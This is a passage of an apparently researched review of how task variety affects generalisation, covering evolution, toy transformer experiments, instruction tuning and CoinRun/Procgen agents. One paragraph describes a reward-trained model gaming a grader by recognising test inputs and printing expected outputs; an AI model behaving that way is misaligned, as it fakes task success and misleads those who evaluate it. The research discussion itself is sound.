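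Another alternative is bet-hedging, in which organisms spread their risks instead of predicting what will happen. Suppose a desert plant's seeds each produce four new seeds if they germinate before a wet year and none if they germinate before a dry one, while dormant seeds always survive. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and the seeds can't tell which is coming. If all the seeds germinate every year, the first dry year destroys the lineage. If a third germinate each year, the number of seeds doubles in a wet year and falls by a third in a dry one, which compounds to average growth of about 15% a year. The plant does well in an unpredictable environment without learning. In Stephens's model, learning has no advantage here because the seeds have no useful information to learn from.

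### Modules and general intelligence

Even where selection favoured more cognition, it may have produced many specialised abilities rather than general intelligence. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that the human mind contains many mechanisms that evolved for particular problems, such as choosing food, choosing mates and detecting cheats. They hold that success differs from one problem to the next, so no single learning rule could solve them all well. A person also can't discover by trial and error which choices lead to more great-grandchildren. A fully general learner would have too many possible actions to try, while a specialised mechanism has useful assumptions built in.

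Their best-known evidence comes from a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. People see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". Usually fewer than a quarter choose correctly. Many more succeed when breaking the rule means taking a benefit without meeting the condition for it, which Cosmides interprets as evidence of a mechanism for detecting cheaters. Dan Sperber and colleagues replied in 1995 that changes in wording and context can also make rules unrelated to cheating much easier to check, so the improvement doesn't require such a mechanism.

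*The Evolution of General Intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews evidence for a more general ability. Mice that learn one task quickly tend to learn others quickly, and some primate species do better than others across a wide range of tests. We would not expect these correlations if abilities were fully independent. The evidence is less consistent for differences between individuals of the same non-human primate species. The correlations could also have other causes, since a healthy or well-motivated mouse may do better at every task even if it uses a separate mechanism for each.

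Burkart and colleagues also distinguish modules that evolved from modules that develop through learning. Reading, for example, becomes fast and automatic, but writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for reading it. An adult's specialised skill may therefore come from a general learning ability, much as a general search procedure could produce its own heuristics.

Evolution can also specialise learning itself. Dunlap-Lehtilä's *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009) reports a second fruit-fly experiment, in which some populations lived where smells were reliable signals and others where colours were. After 40 generations, each population had become better at learning about the kind of signal that was reliable in its environment. Both sides of the modularity dispute can accept this result, because the flies learned from experience but did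 not learn equally well about everything.

### Goals that share subproblems

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, simulated the effect of changing goals directly. They evolved populations of small electronic circuits and scored each circuit on how well it computed a target function of four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. One pair of goals was

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

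(X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

XOR gives a positive answer when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Both goals require the same two XOR calculations but combine the answers differently.

With one fixed goal, the circuits usually evolved into networks that were hard to divide into parts. When the goal switched every 20 generations, they evolved one part for each XOR calculation and another to combine the answers. A few mutations to the combining part could then adapt a circuit to the other goal. Switching between unrelated goals did not produce this structure. In *Varying Environments Can Speed Up Evolution* (2007), Kashtan, Noor and Alon found that switching between goals with shared subproblems also led to solutions in fewer generations than a fixed goal did, and that the speedup was largest on the hardest problems.

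Modularity here means that a network has parts with many connections inside them and few between them. These parts need not correspond to whole abilities such as choosing a mate. The circuits also couldn't pursue whichever goal they were given, because the population had to evolve again each time the goal changed. So if a system needs less training on new tasks over time, reusable parts may be the reason, even if the system does no search.

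Other simulations suggest that the benefits of a changing environment depend on the particular changes. AZoLifeSciences' *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution* (2025) describes a study that tracked many simulated populations in various environments. Changing the environment helped some populations reach higher fitness and prevented others from doing so. Results from one sequence of environments may therefore not hold for variable environments in general.

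### Evolution as an analogy for AI training

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate how one optimisation process can produce another. Evolution selects organisms for reproductive success. Most, including plants, follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance, but human brains also search for ways to achieve goals. This lets humans do things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers. Their goals also differ from the one evolution selected for, since few people care how common their genes become and some choose not to have children.

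The paper calls this an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but says it would not survive close scrutiny. Its formula for dividing a training budget doesn't depend on the analogy. Humans show that selection on results can produce general steering, but we can't tell from one species how often this happens or whether variability caused it.

A major difference between evolution and neural network training is that the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which can store roughly 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and storing even one bit for each would take more than 16,000 times as much space. Genes therefore have to encode more compact rules for growth and learning. Training adjusts every weight in a neural network directly, so the pressure towards compact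 general procedures is weaker.

Much of what humans can do also comes from learning during their lives. Evolution produced a brain that can learn chess, but a player still needs years of practice. Training a network may resemble that practice more than evolution, since training and practice both change the connections in a single system. If so, the animal evidence is more informative about which learning algorithms work well than about what a network will learn from varied tasks. The comparison with evolution fits better when a trained network can learn in context, because training then shapes a system that keeps learning. Stephens's model would then predict that in-context learning develops when tasks differ from one another but the information within each task is reliable.

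Evolution also selected for reproduction in every habitat, however much conditions varied. AI developers can reward a system for fixing software in one task and booking a flight in another, and can state each goal in the instructions. The biological evidence is therefore more informative about varied conditions than about varied goals. Success also accumulates differently in evolution and in reinforcement learning. A lineage's growth multiplies over the years, which is why the desert plant keeps some seeds dormant. Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward, and by that standard the plant should germinate every seed, because doing so gives the highest average yield even though one dry year would destroy the lineage.

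## How many tasks does a network need before it stops memorising them?

The animal evidence can't show how many different tasks it takes to produce a general procedure, because nobody can count the tasks a lineage has faced. With small neural networks, researchers can set the number themselves. They train a network on examples from K fixed tasks, vary K, and find the value at which the network begins to solve tasks it wasn't trained on.

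### Two ways to fit a line

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that later work builds on. Each task is a hidden list of d coefficients, w, where d is 8 in the main experiments. An input x is a list of d numbers, and the output y is the sum of each number times its coefficient, plus random noise. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It receives a sequence of 16 input-output pairs from one task and predicts each output from the pairs before it.

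Every training sequence comes from one of the K tasks but has fresh inputs and noise. The network therefore can't memorise answers, only the K lists of coefficients. A network that did so perfectly would estimate the hidden coefficients as

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_K w_K, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the total squared error that task i would have made on the pairs so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No method does better on the K training tasks. It amounts to a small library of heuristics, with K stored entries and a rule for choosing among them.

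The alternative is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the inputs so far, one per row, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The formula fits the pairs while pulling the coefficients slightly towards zero. It does not use the list of training tasks, and no method does better on new tasks drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution.

Suppose there is only one coefficient, a slope, and the training tasks have slopes 1 and 3. With σ² = 0.25 and two noise-free examples, at x = 1 and x = 2, the two methods give these estimates:

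| True slope | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a training task) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1.8 (a new task) | 1.00 | 1.71 |

The memorising method is better on the old task and much worse on the new one, where it settles on the nearest slope in its list. At x = 10 on the new task, it would predict 10 and ridge about 17, while the right answer is 18. A network's predictions therefore show which method it resembles. Raventós and colleagues gave the network and both methods the same examples and measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and each method's.

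### Where the switch happens

With up to about 64 tasks, the network closely matched the memorising formula. With more tasks it moved gradually towards ridge, until its error on new tasks was about as low as ridge's. To find a threshold, Raventós and colleagues held K fixed and trained on two and four times as many sequences. The extra sequences made the network less like ridge below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768) and more like ridge above it, even though the training tasks were the same.

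Above the threshold, a network has a higher error on the training tasks than the memorising formula does. The training-budget model of Hubinger and colleagues assumes that training settles on whatever performs best within the budget, but here more training did not move the network towards the better-performing solution. Raventós and colleagues also blurred each entry in the memorising formula by the amount that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better, so it was not just remembering the training tasks imprecisely.

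The threshold depends on the network as well as the tasks. A smaller transformer stopped memorising at somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Adding layers or width raised its threshold, but widening the larger transformer made no difference. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also worsened performance.

### A race between two circuits

An obvious explanation is that the network runs out of room to memorise. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) tests this with a simpler problem. Each of K random items has a label of +1 or −1. The network receives 100 labelled items, then a copy of one of them without its label, and has to supply the label. It can memorise all K labels, or find the matching item in the input and copy its label, which also works for items it never saw in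 training.

The network switched from memorising to copying at about 10,000 items. But its memorising part could learn the labels of as many as 50,000 items given enough time, so it had not reached its capacity. Nguyen and Reddy attribute the switch to learning speed. The time needed to memorise K items grew roughly as K^0.7, while the time needed to learn copying did not depend on K. Whichever circuit develops first removes most of the error, so the other has little left to learn from.

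For illustration, suppose copying takes 5,000 training steps to learn and memorising 100 items takes 1,000. Memorising 1,000 items then takes about 5,000 steps, and memorising 10,000 takes about 25,000. The network therefore memorises the items before it learns to copy only if there are fewer than roughly 1,000 of them.

The theory also predicted that the threshold would rise with the input length raised to the power 1.43, because copying takes longer to learn when there are more items to search through. The measured power was 1.41. Limited room for memorising tasks would not obviously lead to the same prediction. Near the threshold, Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some learned to copy fairly early and others never did, with few in between, so the number of tasks there doesn't determine whether a particular network will learn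 to copy.

A random input usually has slightly more of one label than the other, and the missing label is slightly more likely to be the common one. This weak hint gets the copying circuit started. In another experiment, where every input had exactly 50 of each label, many more runs failed to learn copying and the threshold rose greatly. Hubinger and colleagues had warned that gradient descent needs a path of small improvements to reach a general procedure, and here that path began with a regularity that the finished procedure doesn't use.

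### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a different account, in which a network trades accuracy against simplicity. They studied regression, a version of the labelling problem, and a task of estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a sample. In each, they modelled the network as a weighted average of a memorising method and a general one. The weights depend on

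log-odds of memorising = γT^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

where T is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising method's error is on the training tasks, and ΔC is the penalty for its greater complexity. To estimate complexity, they compressed the code and data that each method needs. The ridge formula has the same length for any number of tasks, while the memorising method has to include the whole list.

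Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the network mostly uses the general method. Evidence for the memorising method then builds up until it outweighs the penalty. The model has three constants to fit in each setting (α, γ and one inside ΔC). In regression, it accounted for about 97% of the variation in the network's predictions on average.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time at which memorising takes over:

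T* = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the takeover time. Adding tasks also delays the takeover, because a longer list contains closer matches to any new task, which shrinks ΔL. A network trained on many tasks may therefore look permanently general only because nobody trained it for long enough. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to the general method. In the urn task, they saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. They accept that the takeover time could become infinite once the two methods make nearly the same predictions.

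This account quantifies the earlier argument that training favours short programs. It also suggests that the preference weakens as networks get wider, since wider networks memorised more and the fitted penalty fell. But a good fit doesn't establish the cause, because a more complex method is often slower to learn too.

### Generalisation that fades

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) separates speed from complexity by intervening in training. Each task is a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from each of ten states to each of the others, like the chance that rain follows sun. The network reads a sequence generated by one of K chains and predicts the next state. It can do this by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain, or by identifying which of the K chains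 produced the sequence and recalling that chain's table.

Below about 94 chains, the network never learned to count in this way. Gibson and colleagues slowed down learning in the counting circuit alone, without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. Counting and memorising were still exactly as accurate and as complex as before, so learning speed itself affects the threshold. When they instead gave the network a label for the chain it was processing, which speeds up memorising, the threshold rose about tenfold. This result is harder to interpret because the label also makes memorising simpler.

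Another threshold lay at about 7,000 chains. Between 94 and 7,000, the network first learned to count and later switched to memorising, which predicts the training chains better. The delay before the switch grew so steeply as the number of chains approached 7,000 that Gibson and colleagues infer that the network never switches above that number. No finite training run can confirm this, and a second estimation method put the threshold nearer 5,000.

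Limited capacity seems to explain this upper threshold. In a simplified model, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognised chain into predictions lowered the threshold tenfold. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since learning speed determines whether a general method appears and capacity determines whether it lasts.

Raventós and colleagues had seen similar fading in their smaller transformer. When the number of tasks was below the threshold, its predictions first approached those of ridge regression and then moved away. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the time before they began to move away. Nguyen and Reddy attribute the fading to weight decay. In their account, the network continues to memorise slowly after it learns to copy. Once memorising handles the training items, too little error remains to maintain the copying circuit against the penalty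 on its weights. In their network, this happened only when the penalty was heavier on the copying circuit than on the memorising one.

Because of this fading, a network could pass a developer's test on new tasks halfway through training and fail the same test at the end, even though its training score kept improving.

### More complicated tasks

When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of coefficients from 8 to 16 to 32, the transformer's threshold rose only from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶ tasks, or about 2,000 tasks per coefficient. The threshold would have grown much faster if the transformer had to see something close to every possible task, as the memorising formula does to handle new ones. If each coefficient could take only three values, there would be 6,561 combinations with 8 coefficients and nearly two quadrillion with 32.

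Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived the same proportional growth mathematically. They analysed a simplified transformer with linear attention, which combines the examples in a single step. Their measure is the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. With many coefficients, plentiful training data and long inputs, this gap is proportional to

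1 − K/d when K < d, and 0 when K > d

The threshold is therefore one task per coefficient. With fewer tasks, the training tasks never vary in some directions, so the network can't learn how new tasks might vary in those directions. Full transformers with 20, 40 and 80 inputs showed a similar transition at slightly fewer tasks.

The estimates of one and 2,000 tasks per coefficient differ partly because they use different definitions. Lu and colleagues ask when a network does as well on new tasks as on old ones, while Raventós and colleagues ask when more training stops pushing it towards memorising. The networks also differ in how much they can store. With 8 coefficients, linear attention has about 64 weights, far too few to store thousands of tasks, and the full transformers that Lu and colleagues tested were small too. The finding that the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the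 number of coefficients is better supported than either estimate of how many tasks each coefficient requires.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) shows that networks trained on the same tasks can differ widely in how well they handle new ones. It compares two networks, one with about 1,000 attention weights and one with about 312,000, trained on 24 tasks, each a curved function with 32 coefficients. After 1.2 million training sequences, the larger network had a lower error on the training tasks (0.037 against 0.046) but nearly twice the error on new ones (0.657 against 0.354). This may not be due to size alone, because the smaller network also adjusted its own curve, while the larger one used a fixed set of curves.

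### When more varied tasks did not help

Meta-learning trains a system on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. In *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2023) found that, contrary to the usual view, more diverse training tasks brought no significant improvement and sometimes made performance worse. They compared eight ways of choosing training tasks across six learning methods and four image collections, according to the AI news site Synced (2022). An earlier workshop version, *Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (2021), reports that repeating a handful of tasks many times worked about as well as sampling uniformly from all of them.

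One likely reason for the difference is that the transformers had to discover a general method, while many meta-learning systems have one built in. Prototypical networks, one of the six methods, average the example images in each class and assign a new image to the class with the nearest average. This works for any set of classes, so the network only has to learn useful visual features, which may take only a few tasks.

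The image tasks may also have had little effective diversity. Telling five dog breeds apart and telling five kinds of bird apart are different tasks, but they can rely on many of the same features. In *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, Miranda found that when diversity was low, a popular meta-learning method did no better on new tasks than ordinary transfer learning, which trains one set of features and reuses it. If all the image benchmarks have low diversity, changing how tasks are chosen within them would make little difference. The regression results are also consistent with a null result, because a network that already matches ridge regression has almost nothing to gain from another thousand tasks.

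### From prediction to action

These networks all make predictions rather than act for a reward. A regression network receives its exact error on every prediction, whereas the delivery robot receives one score after hundreds of movements. Such sparse feedback would probably slow the learning of both general methods and tricks, but the regression results don't show which it would slow more. The regression network is also given informative examples, while a robot in a new building has to explore to find them, and a wrong turn changes what it observes next. Finally, ridge regression handles any task in its family without steering towards an outcome.

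The tasks within each experiment also come from a single family. Every regression task uses the same formula with different coefficients, and the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Because the tasks are drawn independently, K is also close to the effective breadth for a memorising network, which must store each one separately. The overlap between office buildings or between programming problems is much harder to count, and Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide even ordinary text into tasks. We therefore can't use the figure of 16,384 to estimate how many language tasks or agent environments would be enough.

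The competition between circuits may apply to reinforcement learning better than the specific task counts do. If tricks take longer to learn as the number of tasks grows and a general method doesn't, variety should favour the general method there too. That method would still be general only across the kind of variety in the training tasks. For example, training on a million straight-line tasks doesn't require a network to learn to fit a curve.

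## What did adding tasks do for instruction tuning?

Language tasks differ from one another far more than straight lines with different slopes do, and researchers have trained models on well over a thousand of them at once. Most of this work concerns instruction tuning. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents (pretraining), then train it on examples that pair an instruction, such as "translate this sentence into French", with a good answer. This is imitation, not outcome-based training, because the model learns to reproduce the answer word by word. But the experiments address a similar question, which is whether training on many kinds of task helps with kinds left out of the training.

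### Leaving out whole kinds of task

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters to produce FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test each cluster, they tuned a separate model on the other clusters, leaving out any closely related to the one being tested. For example, they removed the datasets about recognising paraphrases before testing whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN did better than GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model, on 20 of 25 datasets.

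Wei and colleagues then held back three task clusters and tuned the model on one to seven of the others. Average performance on the held-back clusters rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. They added the clusters with the most datasets first, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of adding clusters from the effect of adding datasets.

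Tuning helped only the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. It made models with 8 billion or fewer worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up their capacity. In the toy networks, larger models tended to memorise more, but a larger pretrained model also starts tuning with more abilities.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues held out four types of task at once and found gains in a model with only 3 billion parameters, so the size limit was not general. They suggest that a different pretraining method and more varied wording in the instructions might explain the difference from FLAN. Their main model, T0, had 11 billion parameters and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

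Increasing T0's training data from 39 datasets to 49 and then to 55 raised the median score on all five held-out datasets each time. But the largest set included sentence completion, which the team had earlier held out because it might be too similar to one of the test tasks, so some of the gain may have come from training on a similar task.

### More tasks or more examples

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. They tuned models on up to 757 English tasks and tested them on 119 others, all of types left out of training. They also removed any training task that drew on the same dataset as a test task. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. An untuned model with 11 billion parameters scored 30.2, barely more than the 28.5 for copying the answer from a random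 example in the prompt. After tuning, the model scored 62.0, compared with an estimated ceiling of 74.3 for a model trained directly on the test tasks.

Performance rose log-linearly with the number of training tasks, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Adding examples of the same tasks helped much less, and performance stopped improving at 64 examples per task. More tasks could also partly make up for a smaller model. A smaller version of the model trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 48.4 scored by a 3-billion-parameter version trained on 128 tasks.

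In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested a 30-billion-parameter model on new examples of familiar tasks, new tasks from familiar categories, and tasks from unfamiliar categories. As they increased the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,024, scores improved on both kinds of new task but stayed about the same on familiar tasks, so testing only familiar tasks would have missed the benefit of the extra variety.

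Adding whole categories had more mixed results. As the number of categories rose from 4 to 93, performance on new tasks improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, but tended to fall when it contained five. Even the narrowest training set in this comparison was fairly broad, since its four categories contained 673 tasks.

### Whether the gains level off

Chung, Hou and colleagues introduced another large collection, with 1,836 tasks, in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022). In their experiments, most of the gain came from the first 282 tasks. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned five sizes of T5, an older Google model, on random subsets of the same collection. Scores on familiar tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks. Scores on MMLU, a held-out multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, rose log-linearly with the number of tasks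 and were highest with the full collection for every model size except the smallest.

Under log-linear growth, each doubling of the number of tasks adds the same amount, so most of the gain can come from the first few hundred tasks. Going from 8 tasks to 282 takes about 5.1 doublings, and going from 8 to 1,836 takes about 7.8. The first 282 tasks would therefore provide about two-thirds of the gain, although they make up only 15% of the collection. So early gains of this size are weak evidence of a plateau. They do show that each additional task adds less than the one before, and there are two main explanations for this.

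### Redundant tasks

The later tasks may add little that is new. By Longpre and colleagues' count, about 1,550 of the 1,836 tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions. When they gave each source equal weight and then removed Super-NaturalInstructions, the MMLU score fell only from 47.3 to 46.8. Removing a much smaller group of tasks, taken mostly from the T0 project, lowered it to 44.7. Effective breadth therefore did not grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

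This imbalance also makes the log-linear trend harder to interpret. A random subset of 200 tasks would include only about 30 from outside Super-NaturalInstructions, so larger subsets may have helped mainly by including more tasks from the other sources. Longpre and colleagues caution against expecting further gains from adding tasks without attention to their diversity and quality.

One easy way to make new tasks was to reverse old ones, giving the model an answer and having it write the question. Without these reversed tasks, the main model's MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, while its score on familiar tasks stayed at 73.8. Reversed tasks reuse the same text but require the model to do something different with it, which seems to have mattered more than new text did.

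### Abilities from pretraining

The other explanation is that tuning mainly draws out abilities that the model acquired in pretraining. A few hundred tasks might be enough to teach a model that it should carry out instructions, and more tasks would then add less. *LIMA* (2023) proposes a strong version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. *LIMA* tuned a model on only 1,000 examples, with varied prompts and answers in a consistent style. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that people can prefer models tuned on so few examples to models tuned on ten times as much noisier data.

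Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make the hypothesis measurable by looking for the shortest program that gets a model to a given score. The program's length includes any prompt, training data or extra weights it contains. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from below 30% to 72.2%. For a related 7-billion-parameter model, the best accuracy they could reach was 67.6% starting from pretrained weights and 1.1% starting from random weights.

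A short program doesn't show that the adaptation was easy to find, because the measure leaves out the search for it. Pretraining also doesn't seem to supply everything. Further training raised another model's best maths score from 58.4% to 82.8%, though that training included problems from the same dataset as the test. Critics of the hypothesis also point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond a small number of training examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that very high scores may require much more information.

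If the problem is redundancy, adding unfamiliar kinds of task should bring new gains, but if tuning only draws out existing abilities, they should help only where the model already gained the ability in pretraining. When Iyer and colleagues added examples with written-out reasoning to their training mix, the score on two held-out reasoning tasks rose from 12.2 to 31.6. This fits the redundancy explanation, since a small amount of unusual data had a large effect. But pretraining text also contains plenty of written-out reasoning, so the examples may have prompted the model to use an ability it already had. Both explanations are probably partly right.

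### Choosing varied data

More recent work measures and controls the variety of tasks instead of just counting them. *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) trained small networks to apply text-replacement rules. For example, the rule "aa becomes bac" turns "caaba" into "cbacba". With the training set fixed at a million examples, networks trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new rules, however many examples of each rule they saw. Networks trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded. This pattern resembles the thresholds in the toy regression experiments.

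The kind of rule mattered as well. Networks trained only on rules with highly repetitive patterns, such as "aaabbbccc", failed on less repetitive ones. Mixing several kinds of pattern helped, provided there were enough rules. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to apply a particular set of algebraic rules and tested it on more complicated expressions. Replacing some of the training examples with ones that used other rules improved its accuracy, but replacing too many reduced it. When the training budget is fixed, adding variety leaves fewer examples of the target task.

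Large collections of real instructions contain a lot of redundancy. Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million and got an average score of 50.8 on seven tests, compared with 50.9 for the whole pool. Their method chose examples that a language model represented similarly to sample questions from those tests, so the training data was partly fitted to the tests. When they used a newer model and pool, taking the sample questions from a different benchmark lowered the average from 76.1 to 67.3, while random selection scored about 74.7. Models trained on small, well-chosen datasets can therefore do well on known tests without gaining general ability.

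Other selection studies favour variety. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports lower scores after removing either of two steps that kept its selection diverse, although the reduced method still outperformed training on all the data. In *D3* (2025), adding examples improved the stronger selection methods at first and then made them worse, which the paper attributes to redundant and lower-quality data. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) proposes a measure of diversity based on how far apart examples are and how densely packed the data is around each one. The measure correlates well with performance after tuning, but the paper tests it on only two fairly small models and two general benchmarks.

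The difference between quantity and variety is especially clear when instructions are generated automatically. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes turning pretraining documents into instructions using about 18 million templates. The number of different templates in use grew roughly as the number of documents raised to the power 0.24, so ten times as many documents used only about 1.7 times as many templates. Even this may overstate the growth in effective breadth, since two templates can require the same policy.

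It is less clear how far the benefits of this variety extend to tasks unlike those used in tuning. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), tuned models did better on tasks closer to those in their tuning data, but the trend was not statistically significant, possibly because the experiment included few test tasks.

### What carries over to training on results

Holding out whole clusters is useful for outcome-based training too. A delivery robot's developers would learn more about how well it generalizes by holding out all hospitals, and any clinics that resemble them, than by holding out one office building. The results also support considering effective breadth as well as the number of tasks. The goal also has to be part of the input. When Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from FLAN's training data, or replaced them with dataset names, the model performed much worse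 on unseen tasks.

A held-out cluster tests novelty less reliably when the model has been pretrained on much of the internet. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions and answers, which provide direct practice for one of their task types. They checked that their test data had not leaked into pretraining, but pretraining data can include the same kind of task without including the exact test questions. Similarly, if an agent built on a language model handles an unfamiliar environment well, the ability may have come from pretraining rather than from the variety of its outcome-based training.

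These experiments also test only part of general steering. A model that follows an unfamiliar instruction has passed something like the test of sending the robot to the laboratory. But it usually gives a single, often short answer and never sees the result, so the experiments don't test whether it can recover when something blocks its way.

The learning signal also differs. Imitation supplies the right answer even if the model would never have found it, which may be why 64 examples per task were enough. A model trained on outcomes has to produce a success before it can learn from one, so 64 attempts per task may not be enough for reinforcement learning.

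A model rewarded for passing tests can also write any program that passes, rather than learning to reproduce a well-written example. It can find solutions that no person demonstrated, but it can also game the grader by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. Adding a thousand more programming tasks with equally weak tests wouldn't discourage this. Imitation and reward differ less when the answer is a single word, such as "yes", because the word doesn't show how to reach it and a model can learn tricks that produce the right one.

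Direct comparisons suggest that outcome-based training generalises better than imitation. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) found that models trained with outcome-based rewards generalised to changed rules and unfamiliar images, while models trained by imitation tended to memorise the training rules. Imitation training beforehand still helped, because it made the models' output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

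Some of the generalization gap between imitation and reward training may be due to the data and not the training method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that varying the prompts during imitation greatly improved performance on unseen versions of the instructions in two games, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With one fixed prompt, a model can ignore the instructions and still reproduce every answer. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the imitation examples to try to close the gap in models that handle both images and text. A fair comparison of the two methods therefore needs equally varied training data for both.

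## How much variety do game-playing agents need to learn the intended goal?

Video games allow a cleaner test of outcome-based training than language tasks do. The reward can depend only on the outcome, and researchers can generate as many levels as they want, which lets them control how many an agent trains on and then test it on new ones. The agents also usually start from random weights, so pretraining can't explain their success. The experiments suggest that agents can learn to play a game well by training on thousands of levels, but that the number of levels has little effect on whether they learn the intended goal.

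### Counting levels

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching monsters or other obstacles. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. Each agent in the unlimited group saw about two million levels. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a simple network and a deeper one.

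| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of them but only two-thirds of new levels. The deeper network's generalisation gap shrank to 13 points with 1,000 levels, 2 points with 4,000 and less than half a point with 16,000. The simple network's gap nearly closed too, but partly because its training score fell.

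The number of levels needed depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues also tested mazes in which the agent sees only the nearby squares and must remember where it has been. After training on 16,000 mazes, the agent solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap between the two closed only with about 128,000 training mazes. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) then introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games including CoinRun, in which agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In one experiment, the levels always came in the same order, and agents had to finish each one to reach the next. Most became competent at the first several levels, but when the order changed, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

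These results differ from the regression experiments in two ways. Larger networks generalised better in Procgen, whereas larger regression networks tended to memorise more. Adding levels also sometimes raised the training score. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with about 410,000. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels acts as a curriculum, in which agents learn skills on some levels that help them on others. Hubinger and colleagues leave this effect out of their training-budget model, because they assume that every instance needs a completely different policy.

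### Why the best policy for the training levels can fail

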